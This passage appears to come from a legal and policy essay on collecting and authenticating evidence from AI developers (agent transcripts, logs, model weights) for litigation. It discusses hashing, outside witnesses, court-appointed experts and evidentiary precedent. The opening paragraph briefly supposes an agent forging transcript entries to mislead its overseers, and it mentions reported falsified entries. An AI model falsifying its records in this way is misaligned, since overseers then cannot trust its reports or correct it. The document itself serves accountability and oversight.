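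This draft is hard to apply to agent transcripts because it covers AI-generated text, which includes everything an agent writes, even in a genuine transcript. A court would have to distinguish a true record of what an agent wrote from an entry that the agent forged to mislead its overseers. A developer that has publicly reported falsified entries has also given its opponents much of the evidence they would need for a challenge.

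California's case against OpenAI is in state court, where these federal rules do not apply. California courts generally admit a new scientific technique only if the relevant scientists accept it, which could be a serious obstacle for recent methods such as turning a model's internal activity into text.

### When the developer collects its own evidence

A developer under investigation usually decides what to save, makes the copies and signs the manifest. Critics can fairly object that the developer has a motive to leave things out. Hashing does not resolve this problem, because the developer could omit or alter files before hashing them.

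US courts do not exclude evidence just because a party gathered it, since parties normally search their own files. But they are more suspicious of records that a company creates with litigation in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railroad engineer's statement about a crossing accident as an ordinary business record, because it was useful mainly for litigation and not for running a railroad. A developer should therefore find it easier to defend itself with logs it makes every day than with a report it writes after an incident. Opponents can generally use both the logs and the report against the developer.

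The cheapest remedy is an outside witness who watches the capture, hashes a random sample of shards with separate software, and takes away a copy of the root hash. This makes later changes hard to hide, but the witness could be watching the wrong servers, so the data-center operator should supply its own list of the machines that ran the job.

The developer can also give another organization a duplicate as soon as it makes one, so that nobody can alter the evidence without creating a mismatch. This is easy for logs, but a second copy of the weights gives thieves another target, so the developer should encrypt it under the split key described earlier. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* discusses distributed ledgers, mainly blockchains, as a way to avoid relying on one custodian. For a single checkpoint, giving the root to a regulator, a court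 and a university would provide most of the same protection. None of these methods would reveal that the developer had copied the wrong files.

Independent collection is the strongest remedy because the developer does not choose the files. Investigators or a neutral, court-appointed expert can copy the disks and logs with their own tools. They will be slower than the developer's staff, may see trade secrets and private data, and will still need someone to explain the system. They will rarely arrive in time to capture volatile state, so the data-center operator may have to copy it, even though it has commercial ties to the developer.

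When the developer collects the evidence, a written rule for what to save is better than staff judgment. OpenAI used such a rule for its last set of transcripts. The rule should also require the developer to list whatever it searched for and could not find.

In forensic DNA analysis, documentation has been inadequate even where a standard requires it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined laboratories' audits of software that interprets DNA mixtures. The applicable standard requires records that let third parties examine the results, but the audit reports often omitted the necessary data and described the test samples only as "varying" in important respects. A developer could describe its own evidence capture just as vaguely, so a regulator should specify the manifest's fields and ask an outside laboratory to verify a sample of the files.
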